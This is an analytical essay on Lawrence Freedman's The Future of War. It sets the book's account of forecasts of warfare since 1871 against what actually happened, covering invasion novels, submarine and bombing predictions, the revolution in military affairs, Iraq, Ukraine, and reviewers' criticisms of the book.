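# Lawrence Freedman's The Future of War and the record of failed forecasts of warfare

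## The book and what it claims

*The Future of War* (2017), by the British strategist Lawrence Freedman, is a history of how people expected future wars to go, from the middle of the nineteenth century to the 2010s. Freedman compares novels, films, military doctrine and academic theories with the wars that followed. He finds that most of the expectations were wrong, and that many of the people who voiced them cared more about changing government policy than about prediction.

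Freedman is emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London. He wrote the official British history of the Falklands War and sat on the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation under Sir John Chilcot into the 2003 invasion and its aftermath. The inquiry influenced his view of military planning. In an October 2017 talk, published by the Carnegie Council as *The Future of War*, he recalled that the army sent to Iraq was large enough to beat Saddam Hussein's forces but about half the size needed to keep order afterwards. Nobody had prepared the troops for looting or told them what to do about curfews.

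Freedman had been asked to write about the future of war, and he told the Carnegie Council audience that he thought a first chapter on earlier attempts would be fun. He found a mass of material, including numerous books already called *The Future of War*, but the predictions were mostly wrong, which made him question why his own would be any better. The first chapter grew until it replaced the book he had planned.

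### The three parts

Part One has nine chapters and runs to the end of the Cold War around 1990. Freedman starts from the ideal of a short war in which a decisive battle between regular armies settles a quarrel between great powers. This ideal came under strain because wars proved hard to keep short and civilians came to matter more, both as a source of resistance and as targets. By the Second World War, armies and air forces were attacking civilians to disrupt production or to force a government to seek terms, and the Nazis set out to exterminate a whole people. Nuclear weapons then made war between the great powers so dangerous that they avoided it, while their planners looked for ways of fighting that relied less on nuclear threats.

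Part Two covers the years after 1990. The great surprise of the period was how quickly the Soviet Union and its alliance fell apart, which removed the subject of most Western writing on future war. Attention moved to civil wars, which were not new but had begun to draw in Western forces. Freedman describes how Western interventions were tentative in the 1990s, became far more ambitious in Afghanistan and Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and led to disillusion.

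Much of Part Two concerns scholars, including chapters called "A Science of War" and "Counting the Dead" on their attempts to explain war from large databases. A review in The American Interest, *The Future of War* (2017), describes this part as closer to an academic literature survey than to a history. In *Book Review Roundtable*, her introduction to a set of essays on the book in the Texas National Security Review, Schake also found the survey out of keeping with the first half. The survey is more relevant to the book's theme than either reviewer allows. Freedman pointed out at the Carnegie Council that the field's main database, the Correlates of War, leaves out civilian deaths unless they occur in battle, so scholars who relied on it were in effect using the nineteenth-century picture of war as fighting between armies.

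Part Three has six chapters. The first four cover hybrid war (conventional force mixed with hacking and disinformation), cyberwar, robots and drones, and mega-cities and climate change. The last two cover coming wars and forecasting itself. The part is about 62 pages long, according to the Yale Review of International Studies article *The Future of War*, which is short for a book with this title. Freedman returns here to rivalry between great powers and describes how robotics and artificial intelligence revive the old hope of a clean fight between regular forces, this time with machines doing the fighting. He contrasts that hope with the civil wars still going on. He concludes that no single model of future war dominates any more, and that what remains is "a blurred concept and a range of speculative possibilities".

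Besides the hope of a quick victory, Freedman traces the hope that war is dying out. He spends much of his introduction on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries as people came to find it immoral. Pinker measured violence by the share of the population it killed. Freedman objects that this share also falls when medicine improves and more people live past fighting age, even if attempts to hurt others are as common as before. He adds that a global average is of little use to a government with a heavily armed enemy on its border. He cites a count of forty armed conflicts in 2014, up from thirty-four the year before and the most since 1999. One year's increase cannot disprove a decline over centuries, and Freedman himself reports that battle-related deaths fell steeply, from about 240 per million people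 in 1950 to fewer than 10 per million in 2007. But he denies that the trend is steady enough to rely on.

### Sources and scope

Freedman draws heavily on novels and films as evidence of what people took for granted. The works range from those of H. G. Wells, Jules Verne and Arthur Conan Doyle to Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* and *Ghost Fleet*, a recent novel about a war between the United States and China. Some of them influenced policy. For example, Mike Gallagher, then a member of the US House Armed Services Committee, notes in Schake's roundtable that the 1958 novel *Red Alert*, the basis for Kubrick's film, prompted the strategist Thomas Schelling to develop his ideas for a communications link between Washington and Moscow.

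Such sources need care when judged for accuracy. A novelist who describes an invasion to argue for a bigger army does not need to predict it correctly, and Freedman says the intent of this literature "has rarely been deliberately predictive". He wants to recover what people at the time understood about the causes and conduct of war, because those beliefs shaped how they fought when war came. He therefore does not count how many forecasts were right or wrong. Walker Mills, a US Marine officer who reviewed the book for the Modern War Institute at West Point, observes that Freedman leaves that to his readers.

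Freedman covers mainly British and American thinking, with some German and French. He focuses on Britain and the United States because he knows them best and because their place at the top of the international order made them worry about a wider range of threats than most countries did. In Schake's roundtable, Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, who worked with the Pentagon's technology-scouting unit in Silicon Valley, call this restriction the most glaring oversight in the book. They name Iran, China, India, Turkey and Russia as countries with long experience of great-power war, guerrilla war and mixtures of the two. Their examples of the missing literature range from Sun Tzu's *Art of War* to Cold Start, a recent Indian doctrine for limited war. Mills also considers the Anglo-American focus the book's greatest weakness, and repeats a question from the New York Times's review about whether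 Chinese, Indian, Russian and Egyptian thinkers fall into the same mental traps.

Mills also defends Freedman, arguing that a broader book would have been shallower. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the newspaper's question. Freedman's evidence concerns writers in rich and powerful countries, most of whom could survive a wrong guess. It is unknown whether forecasters in weaker states did better. This gap in the evidence is widest in Part Two, since the insurgents and militias who surprised Western armies presumably had their own expectations.

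In the same roundtable, Heather Roff, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory who had earlier worked at the AI company DeepMind, points to a different gap. She counts two brief mentions of the Korean War and calls the treatment of Vietnam light. Without those wars, she argues, Freedman cannot explain how American thinking changed between 1945 and the Gulf War of 1991. Much of the sensor, computing and command technology that modern armies still use came out of American laboratories during the Vietnam War. In 1970 General William Westmoreland, who had led the escalation there, described a future battlefield on which data links and automated fire control would find and target the enemy almost instantly. Roff argues that American planners kept this vision even though the war in which it took shape went badly.

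Roff adds that the US military threw away its field manuals from Vietnam and suffered for it in Iraq in 2003, a connection she says Freedman fails to make. He did make it when answering a question at the Carnegie Council, where he said that American forces had decided after Vietnam that they did not want this sort of war, and so were not prepared when it came along again. Her complaint on this point is about how little space he gave Vietnam in print, and that seems fair.

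### Terms

Freedman starts from an ideal he calls the classical model of war, the expectation that regular armies will settle a political dispute in a decisive battle and the loser will accept the result. In his Carnegie Council talk, he added that in this model the soldiers are trained and disciplined, civilians are not targets, the battle is over in a day, and whoever wins it wins the war. The Battle of Sedan in September 1870 matched the model only at first. The Prussians beat the French in a day and Napoleon III surrendered, but the French then deposed him and kept fighting.

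The appeal of a first blow, a surprise attack meant to win the war before the enemy can recover, follows from the model. If a battle decides the war, the first battle is crucial, and the surest way to win it is to catch the enemy unprepared. Freedman grants that this reasoning is not preposterous, but its premise is flawed, because an enemy who survives the blow can call on allies, industry and a population willing to make sacrifices. Writers on future war thought far less about these resources than about the opening attack. In the 1990s, the same hope took a new form in the revolution in military affairs, the thesis that sensors, networks and precision weapons would make wars quick and cheap for the side that had them. Freedman calls it "an idealized version of classical warfare" (quoted in The American Interest).

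Freedman uses "script", an idea from his earlier book *Strategy: A History* (2013), to mean a story about how a conflict will unfold that guides those who plan for it. Governments always had scripts for great-power war, but Freedman says they improvised almost entirely for civil wars and for outside intervention in them. A bad script does harm because people act on it. The British went into Iraq believing that peacekeeping in Bosnia and supporting the police in Northern Ireland had taught them what to expect. Freedman judges that they ended up struggling even more than the Americans, in a passage that Gallagher quotes in Schake's roundtable.

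This report sorts Freedman's evidence into two kinds of forecast. A technology forecast is a claim that a weapon or capability will exist, or be in service, by a given date. An outcome forecast is a claim about how a war will go: who fights, how long it lasts, who is killed and who wins. The distinction and the labels are not Freedman's, although he comes close to the distinction when he remarks that it was "easier to anticipate the hardware than the politics".

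People often confuse predicting a new weapon with predicting who will win a war. Someone who correctly foresees a weapon can predict victory from it only by assuming that an army will learn to use it well, that the enemy will find no answer to it, and that defeat in the field will bring the other side to terms. Brown and Singh make all of these assumptions when they write, in Schake's roundtable, that whichever country has significantly superior technology will win a future conflict.

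### How strong the verdict is

The harshest claim that readers associate with the book is that forecasters of war get it wrong "virtually without exception". E-International Relations' *Review* presents these words as Freedman's own conclusion and cites page 264. They come from Robert Scales, a retired US Army major general, who was describing the Washington business of betting on the character of future wars. The review on the British comment site Reaction correctly credits Scales and says that Freedman quotes him with approval at the beginning of the final chapter. However, the page number points to the opening of the penultimate chapter, "Coming Wars", because that chapter's discussion of Japan and China as future rivals begins about a page later.

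Scales himself has not given up on forecasting. In the 1990s he ran Army After Next, a US Army project that tried to work out what land warfare would look like around 2025. In *Forecasting the Future of Warfare*, Scales (2018) defends the exercise as a discipline that draws its evidence from history, recent wars and war games. He acknowledges that his team misjudged how quickly the technologies it was counting on would mature. That error fed into Future Combat Systems, a modernisation programme on which the Army lost 18 billion dollars. The team also "completely missed" the world after 11 September 2001, failing to foresee whom the United States would be fighting. Scales prefers the standard of the historian Michael Howard, who thought the purpose of looking ahead was to avoid getting the future terribly wrong. Howard taught Freedman, who dedicated *The Future of War* to him.

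Freedman's own verdict is milder than the one he quotes. In the passage that The American Interest reproduces, he writes that many forecasts of war "will deserve to be taken seriously. They should all ..." He is advising readers how to treat forecasts, without claiming that nearly all of them fail, so planners can still make some use of them. Neiberg (2018), in *Predicting War*, points out that strategists have to think about the future whether or not they are good at it, because decisions about equipment, deployments and alliances depend on it.

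Freedman doesn't quite keep to his own rule either. According to Reaction, he says on the penultimate page that predicting the incidence and form of future wars would go against the spirit of the book. Yet he told his Carnegie Council audience that the best prediction is more of the recent past, "endless civil wars that never quite conclude". He also expects the great powers to go on competing below the threshold of a major war, according to E-International Relations, though he is careful not to sound certain. Both are outcome forecasts, but they are much safer than most of the forecasts he collects because they give no dates and assume continuity.

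## What was forecast from 1871 on, and what happened

### The first blow

In 1871 George Chesney, a British army officer, published *The Battle of Dorking*, a story in which a German army crosses the Channel and defeats a brave but unprepared British force in Surrey. Chesney wanted a stronger army, and many writers copied his method. The BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war* mentions Erskine Childers's *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903), about a German raid, and William Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910* (1906). No German army ever landed in Britain, but such stories fed a panic about German spies. In his Carnegie Council talk, Freedman connected the founding of MI5, the British counter-espionage service, to one such scare.

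Chesney wrote with Sedan fresh in mind, but the war had gone on for almost five months after that battle. Bismarck, who led the Prussian government, worried that another power would join in if the French held out, and he pressed for ruthless measures. Prussia won, but Freedman argues that the peace terms were far harsher than a surrender after Sedan would have brought, and that this caused much of the later trouble between the two countries. War planners across Europe admired Sedan and, according to The Economist's *Optimism has made wars likelier and bloodier* (2017), paid little attention to what followed.

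In August 1914 the German general staff tried to repeat the victory at Sedan. Its chief, the nephew of the general who had won there, planned to defeat France in one great battle before Russia could bring its full strength to bear. The attack stalled, and the war lasted until November 1918. The Germans remembered the French resistance of 1870, so when they entered Belgium they rounded up men who might form militias. The atrocities that resulted inflamed British opinion. The Germans had tried to suppress popular resistance in advance, but they hadn't asked whether a country that might resist would accept defeat after losing a battle.

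It is less clear how many people in 1914 expected a short war. The Economist says nearly all the belligerents did. Saku Panditharatne, a technology entrepreneur who wrote for Schake's roundtable, doubts that leaders literally believed the war would be over by Christmas. She thinks they expected contained battles like those of the previous century, but with machine guns in place of muskets. Either way, very few foresaw the scale of the killing.

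Freedman's best evidence comes from 1941. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June (Operation Barbarossa), and Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December. Both attacks caught the defenders unprepared and did enormous damage, but both attackers were completely defeated by 1945. Both countries were relying on earlier successes. Germany had overrun much of western Europe within weeks in 1940, and Japan had opened its wars of 1894 and 1904 with surprise attacks.

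Pearl Harbor fits the pattern less neatly than Barbarossa. The Dignified Rant (2023), a blog on military affairs, points out that Japan planned a short offensive, not a short war. It meant to seize oil and a defensive perimeter, and then expected the Americans to tire of dying to break through. Japan's forecast underestimated American willingness to fight, which the surprise attack itself probably did a good deal to increase.

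The Soviet Union and the United States, both attacked by surprise in 1941, concluded that they must never let anyone surprise them again, rather than that it is foolhardy to attack a stronger country and hope for the best. Soviet planners went on thinking about a land attack from Germany, and American planners about an attack without warning. Freedman writes, in a sentence that Schake quotes, that first blows "were not taken as warnings of the folly and futility of aggression". Part of the reason is that these planners were responsible for defence, and final victory had not spared the Soviet Union an invasion that killed more than twenty million of its people. An enemy might also attack even when it was unwise to do so. Freedman (2025), in *The Age of Forever Wars*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, observes that strategists who know how often surprise attacks disappoint still worry that an enemy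 has more faith in them. That is a good reason to guard against a first blow, but not to assume that it will win the war.

The American fear survived into the nuclear age as the "nuclear Pearl Harbor". Through the 1950s and early 1960s, strategists debated whether one side could destroy the other's bombers on their bases and missiles in their silos before they could retaliate. Freedman told the Carnegie Council that this was conceivable at only one moment, in the early 1960s. The attacker would also have had to find the submarines at sea and trust that the enemy would not launch its missiles on warning. Strachan remarks in *The Direction of War* that fear of nuclear weapons shaped debate to a degree that can look disproportionate in hindsight, though people could hardly have known that at the time. Both superpowers spent heavily on forces that could survive a first strike, and the fear may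 have helped to prevent an attack, so the absence of one should not be counted as a simple failure of prediction.

Computers brought forecasts of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", in which an enemy would shut down a country's power, banks and air traffic control at once. Speaking in 2017, Freedman described something more constant and less dramatic, such as attempts to overload websites and interference in elections. He expected cyberattacks to accompany every conflict but not necessarily to decide any.

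### Attacks on civilians

Arthur Conan Doyle came much closer to forecasting a real campaign than the invasion novelists did. In his story "Danger!", the small country of Norland is about to give in to a British ultimatum when a naval captain offers to starve Britain with eight submarines. The captain sinks food ships regardless of their flag or the laws of war. Wheat nearly doubles in price, mobs attack officials, and Britain asks for peace.

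A review of Freedman's book by the Australian society Military History and Heritage Victoria dates Conan Doyle's story to 1912, but the Strand Magazine published it in July 1914, the month before Britain went to war. It is less certain when he wrote it. According to Price (1996), in *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine*, he later said he wrote it about eighteen months before the war, while one biographer preferred the winter of 1913 or the following spring. In a letter to the Daily Mail in October 1914, Conan Doyle (1914) said he had written it that spring. The letter is the earliest of these statements and probably the most reliable.

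The Strand printed the story with comments from naval experts, including seven retired admirals. Admiral Penrose Fitzgerald did not think that any civilised nation would torpedo unarmed merchant ships. Admiral Henderson predicted that sinking neutral vessels would backfire on whoever did it, and Admiral Domvile called the whole idea "most improbable". One respondent expected the submarine commander's own side to shoot him. But the naval writer Arnold White agreed that Britain's food supply was the weak point of the empire.

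The sceptics had some grounds for their view. Price notes that a submarine had sunk only one ship in wartime, in 1864. The rules of naval warfare also required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship rather than sink it on sight. A submarine that surfaced to do this exposed itself to attack, and it had no crew to spare for a captured ship and no room for prisoners. A submarine that kept to the rules was therefore nearly useless against trade. The admirals inferred that submarines would leave merchant ships alone, but the German navy eventually decided to break the rules.

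In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone. On 7 May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing 1,198 people, including 128 Americans. Germany limited its attacks after the outcry, then resumed unrestricted attacks in February 1917. By April its submarines were sinking one in four ships that entered the zone, and Britain had about six weeks' supply of food.

Conan Doyle correctly foresaw that submarines would attack Britain's supplies. In his story, by Price's reckoning, eight submarines force a peace in thirty-three days. In the First World War, Britain organised convoys, the United States joined the fighting, and Britain did not surrender. Conan Doyle had made a better forecast in a magazine article of February 1913, where he wrote that submarines could not cut off the country's supplies entirely but would raise prices and cause privation. He presumably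 made Britain collapse in the story because he was campaigning for home-grown food and a Channel tunnel. He later defended the story by saying that he had set it some years ahead, when submarines would have improved, but Britain also survived the much larger submarine campaign of the Second World War.

After 1918 strategists made the opposite error. They now assumed that an enemy would attack civilians, and they expected bombing to cause such panic that people would force their government to sue for peace. Freedman says the air raids of the First World War had provided no evidence for this. The Second World War did not open with the massive raids many had expected, but the restraint broke down, and the bombing of London, Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo followed. British and German civilians endured bombing for years without overthrowing their governments.

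Japan is a hard case for the view that attacking civilians doesn't win wars. It surrendered days after the United States dropped a second atomic bomb, on Nagasaki, and Freedman allows that this may have persuaded its leaders that more would follow. He calls it an awful question whether threatening civilians can end a war quickly. He also warns against the comfortable belief that cruelty never works, because although research suggests it is often counterproductive, a desperate government can sometimes win by using it.

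### The wars that planners left out

Freedman criticizes the revolution in military affairs for preparing Western forces to face an enemy who would fight as they did. NATO had first wanted the new sensors, data links and guided weapons to stop Soviet tank armies without using nuclear weapons. In 1991 the United States and its allies used them to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the speed of the victory persuaded many officers that future wars would go the same way.

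The invasion of Iraq in 2003 seemed at first to confirm it, because the Iraqi army collapsed quickly. But the Americans and British then faced insurgents who fought in cities with suicide bombers and homemade explosives, and precision weapons were of little help against them. Mike Gallagher notes in Schake's roundtable that Freedman shows three American presidents announced the end of combat in Iraq, each time prematurely.

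The larger omission was civil war. According to the book's introduction, the number of recorded conflicts rose from 1945 until the early 1990s, although wars between states remained rare. Penguin's summary of the book says that Western writers on future war paid little attention to civil wars until their own governments began to intervene in them. The classical model did not account for such wars, which often have no regular army on one side, no decisive battle and no loser with the authority to accept a result. Freedman (2025) mentions that the parties in Sudan have signed more than 46 peace treaties since independence in 1956.

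Scholars who did study civil wars had trouble forecasting them too. In 2011 five Norwegian researchers built a statistical model and concluded that the proportion of countries in conflict would halve by 2050, mainly because poverty would fall. Their data stopped in 2010, and they did not mention Syria, where a war soon began. One of the project's leaders conceded in 2012 that the model needed to include moves towards democracy. Freedman thinks the flaw was more basic, since a model built on population and economic growth could not account for political upheaval. It is too early to call the forecast for 2050 wrong, but Rand, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Wars Increasingly Difficult to End?*, report that the number of armed conflicts has increased in recent years.

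### Wells and Bloch

Some forecasts came true, and H. G. Wells made more of these than anyone. He described armoured fighting machines in 1903, thirteen years before the British army used tanks in battle. In *The World Set Free* (1914), he wrote about atomic bombs and placed the scientific breakthrough behind them in the early 1930s. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel at about that time. Freedman says Szilard, who was probably the first scientist to see the danger, took the name "atomic bomb" from it.

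Wells was far less reliable on what the weapons would lead to. He hoped that war would become so awful that humanity would give up nation-states and form a world government. Freedman gives him some credit, since fear of nuclear weapons has helped keep the great powers from fighting each other, but nation-states still exist. Wells did forecast one outcome remarkably well. In *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), a world war begins over a clash between Germany and Poland in January 1940, four months after the real one began. But the war in the book then drags on for about ten years, and a world state emerges from the ruins.

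In a six-volume study published in 1898, the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch worked out what existing rifles and artillery would do to soldiers advancing in the open. He concluded that armies would have to dig in and that neither side would be able to win a decisive battle. This describes the Western Front well, and Bloch understood the battlefield better than the general staffs did. He also expected the strain to bring famine, bankruptcy and revolution, and he hoped that governments would see this and stop regarding war as a usable instrument. But he underestimated how long societies would endure a war. Revolution came to Russia in 1917 and to Germany in 1918, after years of fighting, and Britain and France held out to the end.

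### The Gulf War and the case for superior technology

Brown and Singh, the Pentagon technology scouts in Schake's roundtable, think Freedman picked the wrong cases, because the aggressors who failed in his examples did not have better technology than their enemies. In the last 150 years, they write, "where there was superior technology, there was decisive victory". Their main example is the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces with satellite navigation, night vision and laser-guided bombs defeated what they call the sixth largest army in the world within days and with few casualties. They say the stalemates in Korea and Vietnam happened because political leaders were unwilling to use all of America's military technology.

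They have a point about the world wars. Neither Germany nor Japan had a general technological lead over the coalition it ended up fighting, so their defeats in 1945 are weak evidence of what such a lead can do, and the American wars are a better test.

Technology explains why the Iraqi army lost so fast in 1991, but not why the war stopped there. Freedman (2025) attributes the success to a limited aim, because President George H. W. Bush wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. When the United States fought Iraq again in 2003, its technological advantage was at least as large, since its weapons had improved for twelve years and sanctions had weakened the Iraqi army. It again won the opening campaign quickly, but it had set out to replace the government, and years of violence followed. The difference in the result came from the political aim. The 1991 victory was also less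 final than it looked, since the conflict with Saddam went on for twelve years and ended in the 2003 invasion.

Korea and Vietnam fit Brown and Singh's explanation only if "all" means nuclear weapons. The United States used its conventional technology freely in both wars. It bombed Korea heavily, including with napalm, and much more poorly equipped Chinese troops still drove its army back. Heather Roff notes in the same roundtable that the United States raised its forces in Vietnam from 16,000 in 1963 to more than 536,000 in 1968.

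The claim about restraint has some truth. Gibson (2025), in *Clausewitz*, a Hoover Institution essay, also names concern over nuclear escalation among the reasons American leaders limited the force they used. But this undermines the argument it is meant to rescue, because a weapon that a government dares not use for fear of starting a larger war gives no decisive advantage in the smaller one. And if every failure to win shows that leaders held something back, no defeat could count against the theory. Brown and Singh partly avoid the difficulty by treating regional and civil wars as a separate category in which technology and wealth were not factors. But the United States had an overwhelming lead in both in Afghanistan, and the Taliban returned to power.

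A narrower version of their claim holds up. A better-equipped army can beat another regular army quickly, and the victory can last if the winner wants little more than that. Freedman accepts that quick wars happen. India defeated Pakistan in thirteen days in 1971, and Britain retook the Falklands in 1982 within about ten weeks of the Argentine landing. That landing was itself a first blow that failed, because Argentina had expected the British to accept the loss. Israel's victory of June 1967, which began with a surprise attack and took less than a week, is a harder case for Freedman. He replies that it left Israel ruling a resentful population and created the conditions for many later wars. That is true, but few governments facing three hostile armies would have refused such a victory.

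### Russia's short war

Russia repeated the old error of expecting a quick victory when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to *The misfortunes of war* (Engelsberg Ideas), the Russians assumed they could subjugate the country in ten days. Freedman (2025) writes that they expected Russian speakers to welcome them, thought the government in Kyiv lacked legitimacy and would fall easily, and believed Western promises of support would amount to little. These assumptions proved wrong within days. The last three were forecasts of political outcomes, so a more accurate count of tanks would not have corrected them.

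Freedman suggests that Russia might have done better if it had attacked only the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. When the first plan failed, President Putin enlarged his aims. He annexed four more provinces and told Russians that they were in an existential struggle with NATO, which made the war harder to end. More than four years after the invasion, *Managed Instability* (Kolbin, 2026) still described it as a war that might continue indefinitely.

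In *The Age of Forever Wars*, Freedman tries to explain why planners keep making this mistake, which he calls the short-war fallacy. He argues that nobody can make a case for knowingly starting a long war, and that a general who admits a war might drag on seems to doubt his own army. So plans for short wars go forward even when everyone knows the history. Insurgents often expect to lose a quick fight, so they plan to outlast the enemy, as the Taliban did.

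Freedman wants governments to match their military plans to political aims they can achieve, and to build up enough weapons and industry that an enemy cannot count on a quick win. He does not recommend preparing for wars of indefinite length, which few countries could afford. His evidence is well-chosen examples. He says that since the Cold War many more wars have bogged down than have ended quickly, but he doesn't count them, so a planner cannot learn from the essay how often a short-war plan succeeds.

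In *Iran and the Forever War Trap* (2026), Freedman applied the same argument to the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which he said had "already failed as a short war". He contrasted it with the American raid on Caracas that January, which seized President Nicolás Maduro and had few other aims. By August he was calling the Iran war stupid. His definition of a stupid war, in *Good Wars, Bad Wars, and Stupid Wars* (2026), requires that its likely failure "could and should have been known in advance". That is a bold standard, given his doubt that anyone can predict wars. Still, if his record supports any forecast, it is that a plan for a quick and easy victory over a determined enemy will probably disappoint.

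## Why the forecasts failed, and how far accuracy can be measured

### Warnings written to change policy

When Freedman began the book, he expected to write about how hard prediction is. But he told the Carnegie Council audience he found that people who wrote about future war "were not making predictions, they were making prescriptions". They described a disaster to explain how to avoid it. This purpose distorts the forecast, because a writer who wants a government to act needs a danger that looks likely enough to justify the cost and that the recommended policy would prevent. For example, the stronger army Chesney wanted could have stopped the German landing he described.

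Freedman's modern example is Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), Allison warned that terrorists would probably carry out a nuclear attack within a decade unless governments adopted his proposals. In *Destined for War* (2017), he argued that the United States and China were heading for war. Most of the historical cases he had collected of a rising power challenging an established one ended in war, a pattern he called Thucydides's Trap after the Greek historian. He again offered policies to avert the disaster. Freedman described the second book as the same formula applied to a different topic, though he granted that Allison uses it rather effectively.

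No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon. In Schake's roundtable, Mike Gallagher calls Allison's 2004 forecast completely wrong and complains that Freedman reviews it without mentioning this. But the forecast was conditional, and it clearly fails only if governments ignore Allison's advice and the attack never comes. If they follow the advice and nothing happens, either the policy worked or the danger was always small. A decade without an attack isn't enough to tell which, so in that case the forecast can't be counted as a failure or a success.

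Allison's case falls in between. He wanted governments to lock up nuclear weapons and material, and to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They made progress with the first task, but North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. Prevention therefore probably doesn't deserve all the credit for the absence of an attack, and Allison seems to have overstated the danger. Calling his forecast "completely wrong" is still too strong, because ten years without an attack cannot refute a claim that an attack was likely. *Destined for War* is even harder to judge because it set no deadline.

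Advocacy can also make forecasts too optimistic, because someone who wants money for a weapon or consent for an invasion has an incentive to promise quick success.

### Institutions, trends and great breaks

Freedman also blames bureaucracies, which discourage their members from thinking about unwelcome scenarios. An officer who describes a war in which the current plan fails threatens budgets and careers, so planners tend to study wars that suit the forces they already have. For example, *Joint Vision 2020*, the Pentagon's plan from 2000 for keeping American military supremacy, promised that better information would make American forces so fast and precise that an enemy might surrender after minimal resistance.

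The historian Andrew Bacevich reviewed the plan twenty years later in *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, published in The American Conservative. He noted that its photographs showed aircraft carriers, tanks, single-seat fighters and paratroopers, which he took as a tacit promise that each service could carry on as before. The planners had little to say about history, politics or culture. Bacevich admits that the armed forces had not fully carried out the plan when the wars began in 2001, but more time would not have helped with the subjects the planners had neglected.

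A third source of error is extrapolation from the recent past. E-International Relations mentions forecasters of the 1990s who insisted that Japan would be America's next great rival. They assumed that its decades of economic growth would continue. In Harvard Magazine's *The Future of War and the American Military* (2002), Stephen Rosen, a Harvard professor of military affairs, objected that Americans expected terrorism to dominate future war simply because it had happened most recently. He recommended relying on slow trends with a lot of momentum, such as Russia's falling population and collapsing public health, which he thought made a resurgence of Russian power unlikely within twenty years. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine about three months before the twenty years were up. A planner who had relied on the trend would not have expected the war, though Rosen could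 fairly reply that the invasion exposed Russia's weakness.

Forecasters also make the opposite mistake of announcing that everything is about to change. In a talk summarized in NSI's *Thinking About the Future War* (2019), Freedman said that strategists tend to think of each new technology as decisive when it first appears. He also said that some technologies, including aircraft, nuclear weapons and drones, turned out to have uses beyond those strategists had expected. Gallagher notes that the US general H. R. McMaster calls the belief that technology will make war fast and easy a "vampire fallacy" because it is so hard to kill.

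Advocates of the revolution in military affairs made both mistakes at once when they predicted a great break by extending a real trend in computing to fields where it did not exist. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, recalls that they often started from Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, and argued that rocketry, bioengineering and ground vehicles were beginning to improve at a similar pace. Some expected light vehicles driving at up to 200 kilometres an hour to replace tanks, but trends in engines and armour did not support this. Some thought new sensors would make the oceans transparent, but electromagnetic radiation penetrates at most 100 to 200 metres of water.

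Extrapolation can explain almost any forecast that expected too little change, and belief in a great break can explain almost any that expected too much. These explanations do little to help a planner see which mistake he is making now. O'Hanlon's method is more useful, at least for hardware, because he took one technology at a time and asked what physics and current research would allow.

Freedman's last explanation is that the future is hard to predict because "it depends on choices that have yet to be made, including by our governments". In early 1950 American officials said that the United States would not fight in Korea. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson promised not to send American troops to fight wars in Asia. Each statement was out of date within about a year. These men knew their government's intentions, but the invasion of South Korea and the weakness of South Vietnam changed what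 it was willing to do. Clearer thinking, which can correct a bias, cannot reveal a decision that nobody has made yet. Governments do behave in regular ways, however, and Freedman relies on this when he expects civil wars to continue.

### Objections

One objection is that Freedman confuses advocacy with analysis. A novelist who campaigns for a bigger army has a different job from an intelligence officer who estimates an enemy's next move, so the novelist's mistakes are little evidence of how well the officer does. Freedman pays little attention to intelligence agencies, even though fear of surprise attack was a main reason the United States set up a permanent intelligence service after 1945.

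The best reply is that people often forecast war and argue for policies at the same time. Neiberg reports that Freedman calls Albert Wohlstetter's studies of nuclear war "the modern-day version of war fiction". Wohlstetter was a strategist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and his calculations about vulnerable bombers were also an argument for protecting them. Novelists argue for policies too. Neiberg suggests that popular culture is free from the need to recommend policies, but one of his own examples is H. Irving Hancock's series of American novels from 1915 and 1916. In one of them a German army marches through Pittsburgh because, Hancock alleges, President Wilson's administration has left the country unprepared. These examples show that analysts also argue for policies, but not that their forecasts are as bad as the novelists', and Freedman never compares the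 two groups.

Gallagher complains that Freedman shows how often organisations misjudge the future but says less about why. He points to research that Freedman could have used. Irving Janis showed how the desire for consensus suppresses disagreement within a group, and Risa Brooks argued that bad relations between politicians and generals produce bad strategic assessments. Keren Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence agencies judge an adversary mainly by its military capabilities, while presidents rely on their personal impressions of its leaders. The reviewer in The American Interest likewise thought that Freedman left open basic questions about the validity of forecasting. This criticism of the book is right, since Freedman lists causes only in a brief passage near the end. Freedman partly addressed it in his 2025 essay on the short-war fallacy.

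As a remedy, Gallagher wants more regional experts like George Kennan, the American diplomat whose analysis of the Soviet Union he admires. This is sensible advice, but expertise does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Gallagher quotes Robert Gates, who spent much of his career at the CIA studying the Soviet Union, as saying that no one foresaw how fast the communist governments would fall.

A more serious objection is that Freedman neglects the forecasters who were right. Schake would have liked to read more about them, and names Charles Dunlap, a military lawyer who described in 1996 how the United States would lose future wars. The Soviet general staff is an even better case. Its officers had studied how railways, then engines and radios, then missiles had each enlarged the battlefield and sped up campaigns. This helped them see early that American precision weapons could be as effective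 against tanks as small nuclear weapons. They recognised that Soviet industry could not keep up in digital technology, and urged Mikhail Gorbachev to improve relations with the West so that it could catch up. The Gulf War bore out their forecast about weapons, but they did not foresee that their own country would break up before it could benefit.

The US Navy had a similar success in the Cold War. It had assumed that Soviet submarines would try to sink convoys in the Atlantic, but a careful reading of Soviet naval doctrine, combined with secret intelligence, showed that this was wrong. The Navy then planned to threaten the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, so that other Soviet submarines would have to stay near home to protect them. The Americans already knew who their enemy was, and they were studying plans it had actually made.

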